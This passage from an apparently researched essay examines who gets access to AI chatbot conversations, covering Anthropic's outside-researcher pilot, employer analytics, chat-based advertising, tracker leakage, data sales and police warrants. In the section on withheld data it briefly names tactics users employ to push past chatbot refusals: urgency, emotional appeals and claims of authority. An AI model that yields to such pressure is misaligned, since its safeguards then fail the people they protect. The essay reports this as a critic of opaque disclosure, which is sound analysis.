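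This is a question outsiders should be able to ask, because the company has an interest in the answer. Anthropic had earlier published an estimate, also made by Claude, that AI cuts task time by 80%. METR's study isn't fully independent of that work, since it also relies on Claude to estimate how long people would have needed. METR therefore compared Claude's estimates with known completion times from an earlier study of developers, and the two were correlated. A correlation can be high even if every estimate is double the true time, so this check supports comparisons between models better than it supports any particular figure for time saved.

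### How independent the researchers were

The contracts left the questions, the analysis and the conclusions to the researchers and stated that they could publish findings inconvenient for Anthropic. The company could review their work on only four grounds:

- the privacy of users
- information that could help people break its usage policies
- its own confidential information
- the accuracy of the research

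These are reasonable grounds, but the last two are broad enough to be misused. Anthropic requested corrections to the write-ups, which it says concerned how the teams described its software. Its staff also made a more drastic judgement about accuracy when they removed all the results for one badly worded Oxford question, which they suspected had produced misleading clusters. They may well have been right, but sending the results with a warning would have let the Oxford team decide for itself.

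A company can withhold a lot of evidence on grounds of confidentiality. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a separate project, examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, and Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public. It redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help competitors. METR had secured the right to tell readers about this. Questions about how people use a chatbot rarely involve trade secrets, which may be why the pilot went more smoothly. But the two subjects overlap, because METR also hopes to use its pilot study to learn how much AI speeds up researchers.

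Captain Compliance concluded that the researchers were independent but the environment they worked in was not, which seems fair. Anthropic picked groups it knew and trusted to tolerate the problems of a pilot. It ran the software, paid for every run and, where a team needed it, paid for trial runs on WildChat. A Stanford seed grant supported the SALT Lab's study. Anthropic's Societal Impacts team had the final decision on what data to share. It is better for researchers to make that decision than a press office, but these researchers are still Anthropic employees. A group hoping for a second study also has a reason to stay on good terms with the company, whatever its contract allows.

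The choice of conversations probably affected the findings more than any of this. Anthropic left out everyone on its Team and Enterprise plans and everyone who reaches Claude through another company's software. Stanford's paper is about AI at work, yet its sample contains nothing from the plans that employers buy. The sample also leaves out Claude Code and Cowork, in which Claude carries out longer jobs with less supervision, so the finding that people usually lead may not hold for those products. METR's sample came only from consumers who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data. There are good reasons to protect business customers' records, but leaving them out means outsiders know least about business use, which matters most to employees.

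### What Anthropic held back

Anthropic shared most of the clusters that described people breaking its rules, including ones about people seeking help with prohibited activities. It withheld or edited the ones that described how users had got around its safeguards, and told the researchers which clusters it had changed and why.

| Team | Clusters altered or removed | Share of conversations affected |
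|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

The percentages cover only clusters with free-text descriptions, and Oxford's percentage excludes the question that Anthropic removed entirely. Stanford's affected clusters were more than twice the average size.

This reasoning is sound within its limits. If the public learns that people ask Claude for help with some kind of fraud, it can press Anthropic to act. A description of the wording that gets Claude to comply would help fraudsters more than the public. Anthropic also planned to publish whatever the researchers received, so any detail it shared with the three teams would become public.

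But the line between what people attempted and how they managed it isn't sharp. One cluster that Stanford did receive describes users pushing past Claude's refusals with urgency, emotional appeals and claims of authority. That is a method of getting around a safeguard, though a vague and familiar one. Someone at Anthropic had to decide how much detail was too much, and outsiders can't review that decision without seeing what Anthropic removed.

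The withheld clusters also contain the best evidence of how the safeguards fail, which independent researchers might reasonably want to study. Anthropic could show these clusters to a vetted team under a confidentiality agreement and publish an edited set for everyone else. The public would then have to trust the team's account of some of the evidence, as METR's readers already do.

Shao and colleagues write that Anthropic removed fewer than 5% of conversations because they broke its usage policies, but Anthropic says it withheld certain descriptions and left most of the misuse in. If the Stanford version is right, the study describes only well-behaved users, and the absence of misuse from its results is not evidence that misuse is rare. Anthropic reviewed the team's first write-up to check this sort of description, so it is odd that the discrepancy survived into the November paper.

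### Why Anthropic may not repeat it often

Anthropic says the pilot was slow by the standards of an AI company and took a lot of staff time. The conversations were about six months old when the Stanford paper came out. Computing probably cost less than the staff time. At the price Tamkin and colleagues estimated in 2024, running 250,000 conversations through the system would cost about $122. Stanford's long list of questions must have cost more, but the process also needed lawyers, privacy reviewers and people to read every cluster.

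Anthropic finds the wording of questions harder to fix. Its own researchers refine a question over several weeks by looking at the results, changing a phrase and running it again. Outside teams couldn't do that with Claude data, because each new batch of results would have needed another privacy review before they could see it. They used WildChat instead, but some questions that did well on its casual and creative chats produced misleading categories on real Claude traffic, and by then the teams could no longer revise them. Anthropic responded with written guidance on interpreting the results and is looking for better ways to develop questions in advance.

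Some of the overlap between teams was worthwhile. METR's proposal resembled a study in which Anthropic's economists analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Anthropic put the two groups in touch and found that both projects improved. Similar answers from two teams working separately are more convincing than an answer from one, although contact between the teams makes their agreement slightly less convincing.

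Opening the programme to researchers Anthropic doesn't know would add another kind of work, because the company would have to review every new applicant's study design closely. A dishonest researcher couldn't run queries or read conversations, so Anthropic sees the study design as the only real opportunity to extract private information, and it relies on this review to prevent that. The three applicants in the pilot came from groups the company already trusted. Anthropic has invited other researchers to register their interest, but it is still working out what kinds of study it can support and how many it can run at once.

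## The case for employers, product teams and advertisers

The outside researchers in Anthropic's pilot waited months for their results, but a company that buys Claude for its staff can pick a team, ask how its members use the assistant, and usually get a report within a few hours. The company has a fairly ordinary claim to that report, because it pays for the tool and wants to know what people use it for, where it fails, and what they wanted from it but didn't get.

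Businesses that build an assistant for customers can make the same case. If 400 people in a month ask a furniture shop's assistant whether a sofa will fit in their lift, and it can't answer, the shop loses sales and the customers waste their time. The shop can learn from a count of these questions that it should add the measurements, without needing to know who asked. A lot of commercial analysis is probably this routine, and it also benefits the people in the data.

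### Improving the product

Providers' product teams want much the same thing on a larger scale. Anthropic's finding about sycophancy in relationship advice gave its staff something specific to fix, and a product manager could use Stanford's figures on friction. Marketing staff have an interest too, and some co-wrote Google's study of image generation.

A team can learn what to fix from totals, but may need the conversations themselves to fix a model. The technology news site The Stack reported that Anthropic's consumer terms, updated in August 2025, allow it to train on chats from Free, Pro and Max accounts unless the user opts out, and to keep the data for five years. The change did not apply to Claude for Work or to businesses using the API. A self-employed accountant on the Pro plan therefore has to opt out to get the protection that a large accounting firm gets from its contract.

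### What employers can see

Anthropic made smart reports generally available to Enterprise customers on October 28, 2026. Anthropic's *Smart reports, surveys, and pooled group budgets for Claude Enterprise* (2026) presents them as a way to find useful work in one team and spread it to others. An administrator chooses a team, a period of up to 28 days and the products to include. Claude reads a sample of the team's transcripts, groups them into kinds of work and attaches a cost to each. The report also lists what went wrong. For example, many sessions may have failed because nobody had connected Claude to the finance database, which an administrator can often fix in minutes.

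Managers also see how many sessions were personal or off-topic and their total cost, but they can't open those sessions. Anthropic withholds session summaries on restricted topics, including health, family, union activity, whistleblowing, politics, feelings about a named colleague and other personal matters. It also blocks custom questions about these topics, and customers can't turn off either restriction. Resignation is not on the list, although Claude might treat it as a personal matter.

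For other work, managers can read a summary of each session, with real names replaced by "User" by default. The system logs each time somebody reveals the real names. Anthropic's guide gives no minimum group size.

An administrator may easily work out a hidden name by comparing the summaries with a spending report. Each summary comes with a date and the product used. Anthropic's *View usage analytics for Team and Enterprise plans* describes a spending report that lists every person's email address, the products and models they used and what they spent, for dates the administrator chooses. If "User" worked in Cowork on October 14 and only two members of the team used Cowork that day, the administrator can narrow the name to two people. This works best on plans billed by usage, because on seat-based plans the report covers only what people spend beyond their allotment.

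An Enterprise customer can also pull chat data and file contents into its own monitoring tools, according to Anthropic's *Access the Compliance API*. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announces the addition of sessions from those two products, in beta. The stated purposes are audits, security and legal disclosure. Only the organisation's Primary Owner can switch the access on.

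Smart reports give employers information they could already get, but in a form that is much easier to use. Someone with access to the raw chats has to extract and read them, whereas Claude does the reading for a smart report. Owners can also let team leads run reports on their own groups. Anthropic's reason is that team leads are closest to the work. However, they are also the people most likely to recognise an employee from a summary.

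OpenAI and Microsoft show employers less about the content of conversations. OpenAI's *Workspace analytics for ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* describes Task insights, which sorts staff conversations into broad task types and topics. Microsoft's Copilot Dashboard compares how groups of employees use Copilot.

| | Claude smart reports | ChatGPT Task insights | Microsoft Copilot Dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|
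| Default setting | Off | On, except for customers who store data in the EU | On |
| Finest detail | Summary of one session | Counts by task type and by topic or team | Adoption and impact figures for a group |
| Minimum group size | None stated | 10 members for a team to have its own row | 10, which an administrator can lower to 5 |

Task insights doesn't identify individual employees, but a separate OpenAI export lists each employee by name, with a message count and a rank within the workspace.

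Anthropic warns customers not to use smart reports to evaluate individuals or make employment decisions. The warning is less convincing because the company's other analytics rank members by number of chats and include a leaderboard for Claude Code. Employers can already use these figures to compare individuals, and Anthropic has no obvious way to find out why someone was passed over for promotion.

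### A team of 12

In an invented example, the manager of 12 dispatchers at a freight company gets a monthly report. In September, 3 of 300 sampled sessions were about resigning or the right to join a union. In October, 14 of 310 were, a rise from 1% to about 4.5%. The report contains no names, quotations or summaries.

That figure would mean very little to a stranger, but the manager knows that new shifts began on October 6, that a union organiser visited a nearby depot the following week, and that a dispatcher called Sam has just asked for a copy of his contract. The timing suggests what caused the rise. A report on another team with the same shifts would suggest whether only this team is angry.

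The manager might also try to guess who is asking. Suppose one person wrote all 14 sessions. A random guess would be right one time in 12, or about 8%. But suppose the manager thinks Sam's request makes him ten times as likely as any one of his colleagues to be that person. The probability that it is Sam is then

10 / (10 + 11) ≈ 48%

Most of that figure comes from what the manager already believed, which may be wrong. Sam may have wanted the contract for a mortgage application. He could still lose a promotion because of the manager's belief, and he couldn't deny it because he wouldn't know about it.

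Overlapping reports could reveal who wrote the sessions. If a report on all 12 people shows 14 such sessions and a report on 11 of them for the same dates shows none, the twelfth person probably wrote them all. Smart reports use samples, so the counts might not match exactly, but a difference that large would be hard to explain otherwise.

But the company could act on the total without identifying anyone. It could hire lawyers to oppose a union before anyone has joined one, or move the team's work to another depot. All 12 dispatchers would be affected, including those who asked Claude only about delivery routes. A better employer could use the same figure to reconsider the shifts before people leave, which is the strongest argument for letting managers see it.

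Minimum group sizes protect people less than they appear to. OpenAI's threshold of ten counts team members, so a team of 12 passes even if one person asked every question. Clio's minimum cluster size counts the people whose conversations are in the cluster, so it would withhold a topic that only Sam had raised. OpenAI's broad categories probably protect him better than its threshold does, since a resignation letter would be counted under a general heading for writing.

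Anthropic's restrictions would stop the manager in this example from asking about union activity or reading a summary of sessions about it. But Anthropic still includes restricted sessions in its aggregate analysis, and its guide doesn't promise to leave out a topic that only one or two people raised. Questions about resigning are less protected, because Claude might count them as ordinary work.

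### Whether employees can refuse

Administrators control all three products. Microsoft lets a company exclude people from the figures for legal, compliance or ethical reasons, but an administrator has to upload the list. Employees can object, but they would be objecting to the organisation that pays their wages and wants the report, so their consent is weak evidence that they are content with the arrangement.

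Employers can reply that these are work accounts, that many companies already monitor work email, and that anyone with a private question can use a private account. This answer works well for questions about recipes or holiday plans, but less well for private questions about work, because somebody drafting a harassment complaint, or checking whether they are paid less than their job description warrants, may need documents they can only open at work.

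Staff who move to private accounts may take company documents with them. The Stack quotes a source who sees "a huge amount of inadvertent personal account use" even at organisations with Enterprise licences. Conversations in personal accounts fall under consumer terms, so Anthropic may train on them unless the employee has opted out. An employer that makes its staff nervous about the official account could therefore lose some control over its information.

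### Advertising based on chats

Advertisers want to reach people when they are deciding what to buy. Since December 2025, Meta's policy has allowed it to use conversations with its AI assistant to choose ads. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, 2026, for adults on the Free and low-cost Go plans. By August, the company had launched them in Britain, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea, according to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026).

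OpenAI argues that running ChatGPT for hundreds of millions of people is expensive and that ads let more of them use it cheaply. *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, is less sympathetic. It notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling" in 2024, and links his change of mind to internal projections of a $14 billion loss by the end of 2026. Both accounts can be true, because a company losing that much money has to charge users more, offer them less or find somebody else to pay.

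OpenAI gives advertisers totals, such as views and clicks, but not the conversations. An advertiser gives OpenAI its ad and some "context hints", which describe the topics or conversations where its product might be relevant. OpenAI matches these with the user's current chat and, if personalisation is on, with signals from past chats and saved memories.

According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, ads don't appear near conversations about health, mental health or politics, or in temporary chats. If people turn off personalisation, OpenAI stops using their past chats to choose ads but still uses the current one. People on the Free plan can turn ads off, but they get fewer messages and features. OpenAI did not initially offer personalised ads in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

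Even with these limits, a click can reveal something the totals don't. Suppose a recruitment agency supplies a hint describing people planning to leave their jobs. Dana, using ChatGPT this time, clicks on its ad and enters her email address on the agency's site. The agency never sees her chat, but it now has the address of somebody who was probably discussing a resignation. That inference could be wrong, because the hints are not exact-match keywords and OpenAI says it is building guardrails against narrow targeting. But keeping OpenAI's aggregate reports general wouldn't prevent the inference, because the agency doesn't need those reports to make it.

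### Hitzig's objection

Zoë Hitzig, an economist who co-wrote OpenAI's study of how people use ChatGPT, resigned in the week the ads began. In a *New York Times* essay reprinted in DT Next, she wrote that users had created "an archive of human candor that has no precedent", partly because they believed the chatbot had no ulterior agenda. She warned that advertising built on that archive could manipulate people in ways that nobody yet knows how to detect or prevent.

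Hitzig doesn't think ads are immoral, and she expected OpenAI's first ads to follow its principles. She worries about later ones, because advertising revenue gives the company a reason to override its own rules. She compares OpenAI with Facebook, which once promised users control over their data and a vote on policy changes, then gave up both under pressure from its advertising business.

Altman replied that ads help people who can't afford a subscription, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). Hitzig calls that a false choice. She suggests that businesses that use AI to replace paid work could pay a surcharge to fund free access, or that a board with binding powers could decide which conversational data advertisers may benefit from. She also proposes putting users' data in a trust. The surcharge would remove some of the need for ads,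 but a provider that introduced it alone might lose business customers to one that didn't.

OpenAI's approach to ads has so far moved slightly in the direction Hitzig predicted. In February, OpenAI wrote that when several ads competed for a place, it would show the one most relevant to the chat first. By October, its help page also listed advertisers' bids as a factor, which favours those who pay more. Bidding is normal in online advertising, and OpenAI still promises to label ads, keep them out of ChatGPT's answers and keep conversations private from advertisers.

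OpenAI reported in March that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed the ads. This is some evidence that ads don't drive users away. It is weaker evidence that people remain candid, because someone could stop mentioning their debts but still use ChatGPT every day. To detect that change, OpenAI would have to compare what people confide with and without ads, which would mean analysing their most private conversations.

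### Chats that reach outside trackers

Many chatbot companies use other firms' analytics and advertising tools to see how visitors use their sites. In May 2026, Bekos and colleagues measured what those tools collected on 42 chatbot services, of which 25 were general and 17 specialised in health, law or education. They created accounts, gave every chatbot in a group the same prompts, moved between chats and recorded everything the browser sent out. The prompts for the general chatbots asked about the weather in a city and for a dentist in one of its neighbourhoods.

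| Finding | General services (25) | Specialist services (17) | Total (42) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent a conversation's title to a tracker | 13 | 8 | 21 |
| Sent the user's exact words | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Sent the title and, to some tracker, the user's email | 11 | 8 | 19 |
| Sent the title and the email to the same company | 8 | 7 | 15 |

This happened because chatbots typically give each conversation a short title and use it as the web page's title, which tracking tools record. The tools do this because, on a shop's website, page titles show which products a visitor looked at. On a chatbot, the title might be "Resignation letter without mentioning pregnancy". Like one of Clio's summaries, it condenses a whole conversation into a few words, but these services sent each title without grouping it with other people's.

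Among the worse cases, You.com put the prompt in the page's web address, where any tracker that recorded the address would collect it. One health chatbot passed on a test message about anxiety and trouble sleeping. AI Lawyer sent Meta and ByteDance requests that contained both the conversation's title and the user's email. Across the general chatbots, Google received the most requests containing titles or prompts, followed by Meta.

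Bekos and colleagues agreed to tracking whenever asked, used free accounts in the eastern United States, and ran one session per setup, so other users may be less exposed. They could see what left the browser but not what the recipients did with it. Their definition of a leak also excludes data that stays within one company, so they would not count Google's use of Gemini chats or Meta's use of Meta AI chats.

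Several services said in their privacy policies that they didn't sell or share data for targeted advertising, while advertising trackers on their sites collected conversation titles. Carelessness seems more likely than deceit, since the trackers were working as they do on any website. ChatGPT and Grok removed those trackers during the study, and TheLawGPT corrected its settings after the researchers contacted it. The commercial purpose didn't require this leakage, because a product team can count visits and clicks without sending another company the subject of each chat.

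### The trade in conversations

Other firms collect conversations deliberately and sell what they learn. Aiso, a company in Tel Aviv, helps brands measure and increase how often AI assistants mention them. It keeps a database of real conversations, which it describes as licensed, consent-based and stripped of identifying details. Brands have good reason to be interested, since about 57.5% of American adults who use AI at least occasionally said in a July 2026 survey by the marketing firm Semrush that they had bought something on a chatbot's recommendation.

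The database contains little evidence about such purchases. Tannenbaum (2026), in *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations*, examined 317 of Aiso's records and found 67 distinct cases of people looking for something to buy, mostly hotels. The assistant suggested options or places to buy in 52 of them. The user sent another message about the purchase in only 18, and nobody reported buying anything. An AI assistant labelled the records without a human check, and the sample was not random, but better labels would not change the fact that people rarely come back to tell a chatbot what they bought.

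A brand can learn a lot from these conversations about what people want, but little about what persuaded them to buy. Learning that would require linking chats to purchase records, so someone would have to know which shopper had which conversation. The commercial value of these conversations therefore gives firms a reason to undo the anonymity that makes selling the data acceptable.

Consent has limits here too. Dana could agree to sell her chat, but it is about Luis, who hasn't agreed to anything. Some of the conversations for sale were taken without anyone's consent. Bekos and colleagues cite a report of malicious browser extensions that took conversations from ten AI services.

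### What providers learn about their customers

Companies also worry about their own secrets. OpenAI lets business customers compare their use of ChatGPT with the median for their industry, including how many of their staff use it and how often. An insurer might find this comparison helpful, and a median reveals little about any one rival. But OpenAI can calculate the median only because it holds records from many competing firms. A similar count of what insurers were building with its models would give OpenAI, which sells finished products as well as models, an idea of the industry's plans.

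Providers can point to the protections in their business contracts, such as limits on training and retention. Some of Anthropic's customers also manage the encryption keys to their own data, but doing so means giving up smart reports, in which Claude analyses their staff's conversations.

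## The case for governments, and the law on their requests

Employers and advertisers can see only what a provider agrees to show them. A government can demand more and penalise a company that refuses.

Governments ask AI companies for two kinds of information. Regulators say they can't protect the public from harms that only the companies can measure, so they want totals and an explanation of how the companies produced them. Police want to know what a particular person typed, or who typed a particular thing, so totals are of little use to them. A good argument for telling a regulator how many users are suicidal therefore doesn't justify giving the police their names.

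### What regulators ask for

OpenAI's estimate of suicidal planning illustrates the regulators' problem, because no health ministry could have produced the figure or checked it after OpenAI published it.

In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, ordered seven companies to explain how they measure and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers. The seven included OpenAI, Meta and Google's parent company. The FTC also asked how they make money from keeping people engaged and what they do with personal information from conversations. It used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing any company of breaking the law.

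State attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026 as part of an investigation into that company alone. PR Times' *Multiple U.S. State Attorneys General Launch Investigation into OpenAI* (2026) describes a broad demand for documents on advertising, user engagement, data handling and effects on minors and older people. With a subpoena, investigators can obtain material that a company would never publish, such as an earlier definition of harm that produced a higher count. That would help with the problem of a company monitoring itself, because investigators could see what the staff knew and what they did about it.

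But an investigation of one company can also discourage others from measuring harm. OpenAI estimated how many of its users were in crisis, published the result, and about eight months later had to hand over documents on user safety. Nothing suggests that the estimate prompted the subpoena, but a rival that had never made one would have had less to hand over. The FTC's approach of asking competitors the same questions reduces this problem, because each company gains less by not knowing the answers.

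A California law will require one such count from July 2027. Each year, operators of companion chatbots must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to crisis services, without including anything that identifies those users. A company whose software misses most people in distress will report few referrals, so it may look safer than one whose software detects them.

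Regulators rarely need raw conversations for any of this. They might need some to check a company's labels, but a modest sample with the names removed would be enough. They have a good claim to totals and the methods used to produce them, but a much weaker claim to a searchable copy of the records.

### How often the police ask

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page reports 146 government requests for conversation content in the first half of 2026, up from eight in the first half of 2024. Non-content requests are for details such as a user's name, email address and payment records. The table gives OpenAI's counts for four half-years.

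| Period | Content requests | Non-content requests | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 8 | 29 | 0 |
| July–December 2024 | 13 | 57 | 1 |
| July–December 2025 | 75 | 224 | 10 |
| January–June 2026 | 146 | 620 | 28 |

Content requests rose about eighteenfold in two years and non-content requests about twentyfold. The numbers are still small for a company of this size. The 794 requests in the latest period amount to about one for every million weekly ChatGPT users in late 2025.

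Police usually get the data they ask for, at least when they have a warrant. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of 75 content requests, covering 84 accounts, but to only one of ten emergency requests. These figures exclude US national security demands, which companies may report only in wide ranges. OpenAI reported between 0 and 249 of them for that period.

Anthropic receives far fewer government requests than OpenAI. It reported none in the first half of 2025. In the second half, it received two content requests, covering eight accounts, and provided data for both. It also received 20 non-content requests and provided data for seven. Claude had far fewer consumer users than ChatGPT, which probably explains most of the difference.

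These counts leave out the chats that police sometimes read on a suspect's own phone, because the provider never learns of those searches. They also don't show how many people a request covers. A demand to search everyone's conversations for one phrase would count as a single request, the same as a demand for one person's account.

The companies also send the authorities a lot of information about users without being asked. US law requires providers to report child sexual abuse material that they find. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI made 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a US clearing house. According to OpenAI, the center reviews such reports, which may include information about the user responsible, and passes them to the police. Several reports can concern the same person, so the number of people reported is lower. Still, the police probably get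 far more information about users from what providers' software detects than from their own requests.

### When police need a warrant

In the United States, the main statute on these requests is the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which restricts when companies that carry or store people's communications may disclose them. Police can get a customer's name and payment details with a subpoena, which often needs no judge's approval. To get the content of communications, they generally need a warrant. A judge can issue one only after finding probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the search will turn up evidence of a crime.

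Congress wrote the Act with email and early data storage in mind, so lawyers have had to work out whether it covers chatbots. Pfefferkorn argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that it does. For more than 20 years, courts have treated what people type into websites as electronic communications, even though a computer receives it. The Act defines content as information about the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a communication, which fits both a prompt and the model's reply.

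That definition probably covers labels too. "Draft a resignation letter that does not mention a pregnancy" is information about the substance of Dana's chat, so the police should need a warrant for the label as well as the chat. No court appears to have decided this. A cluster's name and size are harder to classify because they don't belong to any one customer.

OpenAI already behaves as if the Act applied. Under its request policy (OpenAI, 2026), it gives US police the content of chats only in response to a warrant or its equivalent. Pfefferkorn found xAI's policy vaguer, because it lists a subpoena, a court order or a warrant without specifying which one is required for each kind of data.

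The Constitution provides separate protection through the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches and usually requires police to get a warrant. But under the third-party doctrine, which the Supreme Court developed in the 1970s, people lose that protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else. The Court held, for example, that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in the bank's records of his account. Applied strictly, the doctrine would remove Fourth Amendment protection from almost everything people type into a chatbot, because all of it goes to a company.

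Whether the Constitution requires a warrant matters even if the statute already requires one, because Congress can amend the statute. A defendant also usually can't have evidence excluded from a trial just because the police broke this statute, since exclusion is a remedy for breaches of the Constitution.

### The Sherlock Holmes warrant

In September 2025, US investigators obtained a warrant for a ChatGPT user they couldn't name. He was suspected of running dark-web sites that hosted images of child sexual abuse. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), he had told an undercover agent about some of his harmless ChatGPT conversations, including one in which he asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q, a character from Star Trek.

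The agent also had text ChatGPT wrote in reply. The warrant described the user by his prompt and those replies, and ordered OpenAI to find the account and hand over his name, login records and other identifying details. OpenAI responded with a spreadsheet, though Cyber Security News reports that investigators didn't need it to identify the suspect.

This was a reverse search, a demand to identify whoever matches a description, but an unusually narrow one. In *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, Pfefferkorn points out that only one person was likely to have typed that prompt and received those long replies, and that the police had good reason to suspect him. She contrasts this search with a demand for everyone who had searched Google for a certain street address, which might identify an arsonist but would also identify party guests and a pizza delivery driver.

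### How labels could make such searches cheap

A company needs only ordinary text search to find a sentence about Sherlock Holmes. Keyword search would work much less well for a warrant covering everyone who had asked about hiding a body.

A system like Clio removes much of that difficulty. Once a language model has labelled every conversation, the company can find all the chats on a subject by selecting rows from a table, which costs almost nothing. If the label doesn't exist yet, the company can have the model answer a new question about every stored conversation. At the price Tamkin and colleagues estimated in 2024, this would cost about $488,000 for a billion conversations. That is too much for a burglary investigation but well within the budget of a national one, and a court might make the company pay some of it.

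Suppose a prosecutor in a state that bans abortion demands every account whose user was pregnant and keeping it secret. Dana's row would match because she asked Claude to leave her pregnancy out of a letter. She has done nothing to suggest a crime, but the prosecutor would now have her name and a reason to read the rest of her chats. A keyword search for "pregnant" would have found her too, but a search by meaning would also find people who had carefully avoided the word.

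It isn't clear how easily providers could run such a search today. Pfefferkorn reasons that if OpenAI could find one account from a prompt, it could probably list several. She doesn't know how far back it can search, how much work that takes, or whether either differs between free and paid plans. Anthropic's safety staff already have some of the necessary tools, since they can trace a cluster to the accounts in it. Those tools would miss any conversation outside the sample, because it would have no label, but a company can enlarge its sample.

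Company policy is one obstacle. OpenAI requires a request to contain enough information to "unambiguously identify" the accounts it concerns, and a demand covering everyone who discussed a subject would not meet that requirement. But OpenAI can change this rule, and a judge might order the company to comply anyway.

Google's experience with geofence warrants suggests how fast demand can grow. Police use these warrants to find out which phones were near a place at a certain time. Google received its first in 2016, 982 in 2018, and more than 11,000 in 2020. In July 2025, it moved the location records onto users' devices and said it could no longer answer such warrants. An AI company would find that harder to do, because its safety staff need to search conversations for the same reason the police would like to.

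### What the Supreme Court decided in *Chatrie*

The geofence warrants led to the most important recent ruling on such data, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). In 2019, a man who appeared to be using a mobile phone robbed a credit union in Virginia. The police had no suspect, so they got a warrant ordering Google to disclose which phones had been within 150 metres of the building during the hour around the robbery.

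Google first gave them records of 19 users, without names. The police chose nine and received two hours of movements for each, including movements outside the circle. They then chose three and received their names. One was Okello Chatrie, who was later convicted of the robbery.

On June 29, 2026, the Court ruled 6–3 that the police had conducted a search under the Fourth Amendment. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that people reasonably expect privacy in their phone's location, even when the police want only two hours of data and a technology company holds the records. The third-party doctrine didn't apply because Chatrie had not shared his movements with Google in the ordinary sense of wanting someone else to see them. Google had the data because he had used a service on his phone.

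The Court did not decide whether the warrant was valid. It left the lower court to decide whether each of the three steps had probable cause and a precise enough description of what the police could take. It also left open whether, even if the warrant was defective, prosecutors could use the evidence on the ground that the officers had relied on the warrant in good faith.

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson would have gone further. She thought at least the second and third steps were unlawful because the officers, rather than a judge, decided whose records to examine more closely. She noted that the police first asked for fuller data on all 19 people and narrowed the list only because Google insisted.

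### Whether the ruling protects chats

*Chatrie* concerns location data and does not mention AI. The argument for extending it to AI conversations rests largely on a comparison Kagan made in her opinion. She called location history a "personal journal" and likened it to emails, documents and photographs, which people regard as their own even when Google stores them. A conversation with an AI about a pregnancy or a debt is more like a journal than a list of map coordinates is.

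Suarez and Mieczkowski (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment*, also cite *United States v. Warshak*, in which a federal appeals court held in 2010 that police need a warrant for emails stored by a provider. They argue that prompts are content just as emails are, and that *Chatrie* weakens the objection that users lose this protection by giving their prompts to a company. In a separate opinion in *Chatrie*, Justice Neil Gorsuch treated the location records as Chatrie's property because Chatrie could edit, export and delete them. That reasoning could also protect chats, since many chatbot users can do much the same with theirs.

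The opposing argument is that an email provider carries a letter to somebody else, but a chatbot user writes to the company's own system and wants it to use every word. *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* (Laperruque and Ringrose, 2026) interprets the decision as asking whether the data is sensitive and whether the person shared it so that the company would use it. Chats are clearly sensitive, but a prosecutor could argue that they aren't protected because users share them for the company to use. The best answer is probably that people want a reply but don't expect an employee to read what they wrote, much as they want Google to draw a map but don't want anyone at Google to follow their movements.

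Precedents on search engines also conflict. Justice Samuel Alito wrote in dissent that Google search histories fall squarely within the third-party doctrine, though he feared that the majority's reasoning would eventually extend to them. Fallon, a lawyer at Robinson+Cole, describes a Pennsylvania ruling that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their Google searches. Colorado's highest court reached the opposite conclusion in 2023, relying on the state's constitution. It also held that judges must examine warrants for records of online searches with special care because searching involves free expression.

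Courts seem more likely than not to give chats constitutional protection when the government demands a named suspect's account. This may change little in practice, because federal investigators already tend to get warrants, and once they have one, little is kept from them. Suarez and Mieczkowski describe a securities-fraud case in which the defendant said he had used AI to research his own defence. In June 2026, a judge in Manhattan refused to cancel the warrant for the defendant's ChatGPT records, though he may still object to the use of particular items.

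It is harder to predict how courts will treat reverse searches. Laperruque and Ringrose set out several standards that courts might adopt. A court could require probable cause to suspect everyone whose data the police receive, which would rule out nearly all such searches. It could require only that each person's data probably contains evidence, which would let the police collect records from witnesses. Or it could judge each warrant on its facts. The Sherlock Holmes warrant might pass all of these tests. A demand for the records of everyone who had discussed hiding a pregnancy should fail even the loosest, since most of those records would not be evidence of any crime.

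A further objection to any reverse search is that the company has to check everyone's records to find the matches, however few there are. A federal appeals court relied on similar reasoning in 2024 when it held that a geofence warrant was a general warrant, the kind of open-ended search authority the Fourth Amendment was written to prevent. Providers already scan conversations for abuse, but in a reverse search the government would choose what to look for.

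*Chatrie* also does not clearly stop agencies from buying data. Laperruque and Ringrose describe how police and intelligence agencies avoid asking a judge by buying records from data brokers. Governments could likewise buy the conversations that firms already sell to marketers. Lopez (2026) warns in *After Chatrie, the Real Fight Over Digital Privacy Is Just Beginning* that without new legislation, the ruling could be a high point for digital privacy.

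### A European comparison

People in the European Economic Area and Switzerland get ChatGPT from an Irish company, OpenAI Ireland, and Irish law governs requests for their data. According to OpenAI, Irish police need an order authorised by a judge to get any user data, except in emergencies. American police can get a user's name and email address with a subpoena. On paper, a user in Dublin therefore has more protection for basic account details than a user in Boston.

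Police elsewhere in Europe have usually had to ask through their governments, which is slow. A French detective would ask the French authorities, who would ask the Irish ones, who would seek an order. An EU regulation on electronic evidence, which applies from August 2026, is meant to speed this up by letting authorities in one member state send orders directly to a provider in another. A judge still has to approve orders for content.

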